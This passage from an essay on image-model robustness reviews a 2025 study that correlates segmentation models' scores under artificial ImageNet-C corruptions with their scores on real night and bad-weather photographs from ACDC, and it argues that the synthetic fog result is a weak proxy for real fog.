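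None of those five sets isolates real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested its effect directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, though on a different task, in which models label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street photographs. They were then tested on Cityscapes images altered with the fifteen artificial corruptions from ImageNet-C at severity 3, and on ACDC, which has photographs of similar scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog.

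| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for photographs taken in bad conditions. That conclusion is too strong, because they did not control for overall model quality, and better models tend to score higher on both tests. The weaker correlations are also a problem for anyone interested in one particular condition.

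The brightness result is easy to understand because the program only brightens pictures, whereas night darkens them. The fog result is more troubling because much of the evidence for a trade-off between noise and fog comes from that program. It lays its cloud pattern over near and distant objects alike, while real fog hides distant objects more. The correlation is only 0.349, so a loss on artificial fog is not good evidence of a loss in real fog, and the trade-off needs testing on photographs taken in fog.
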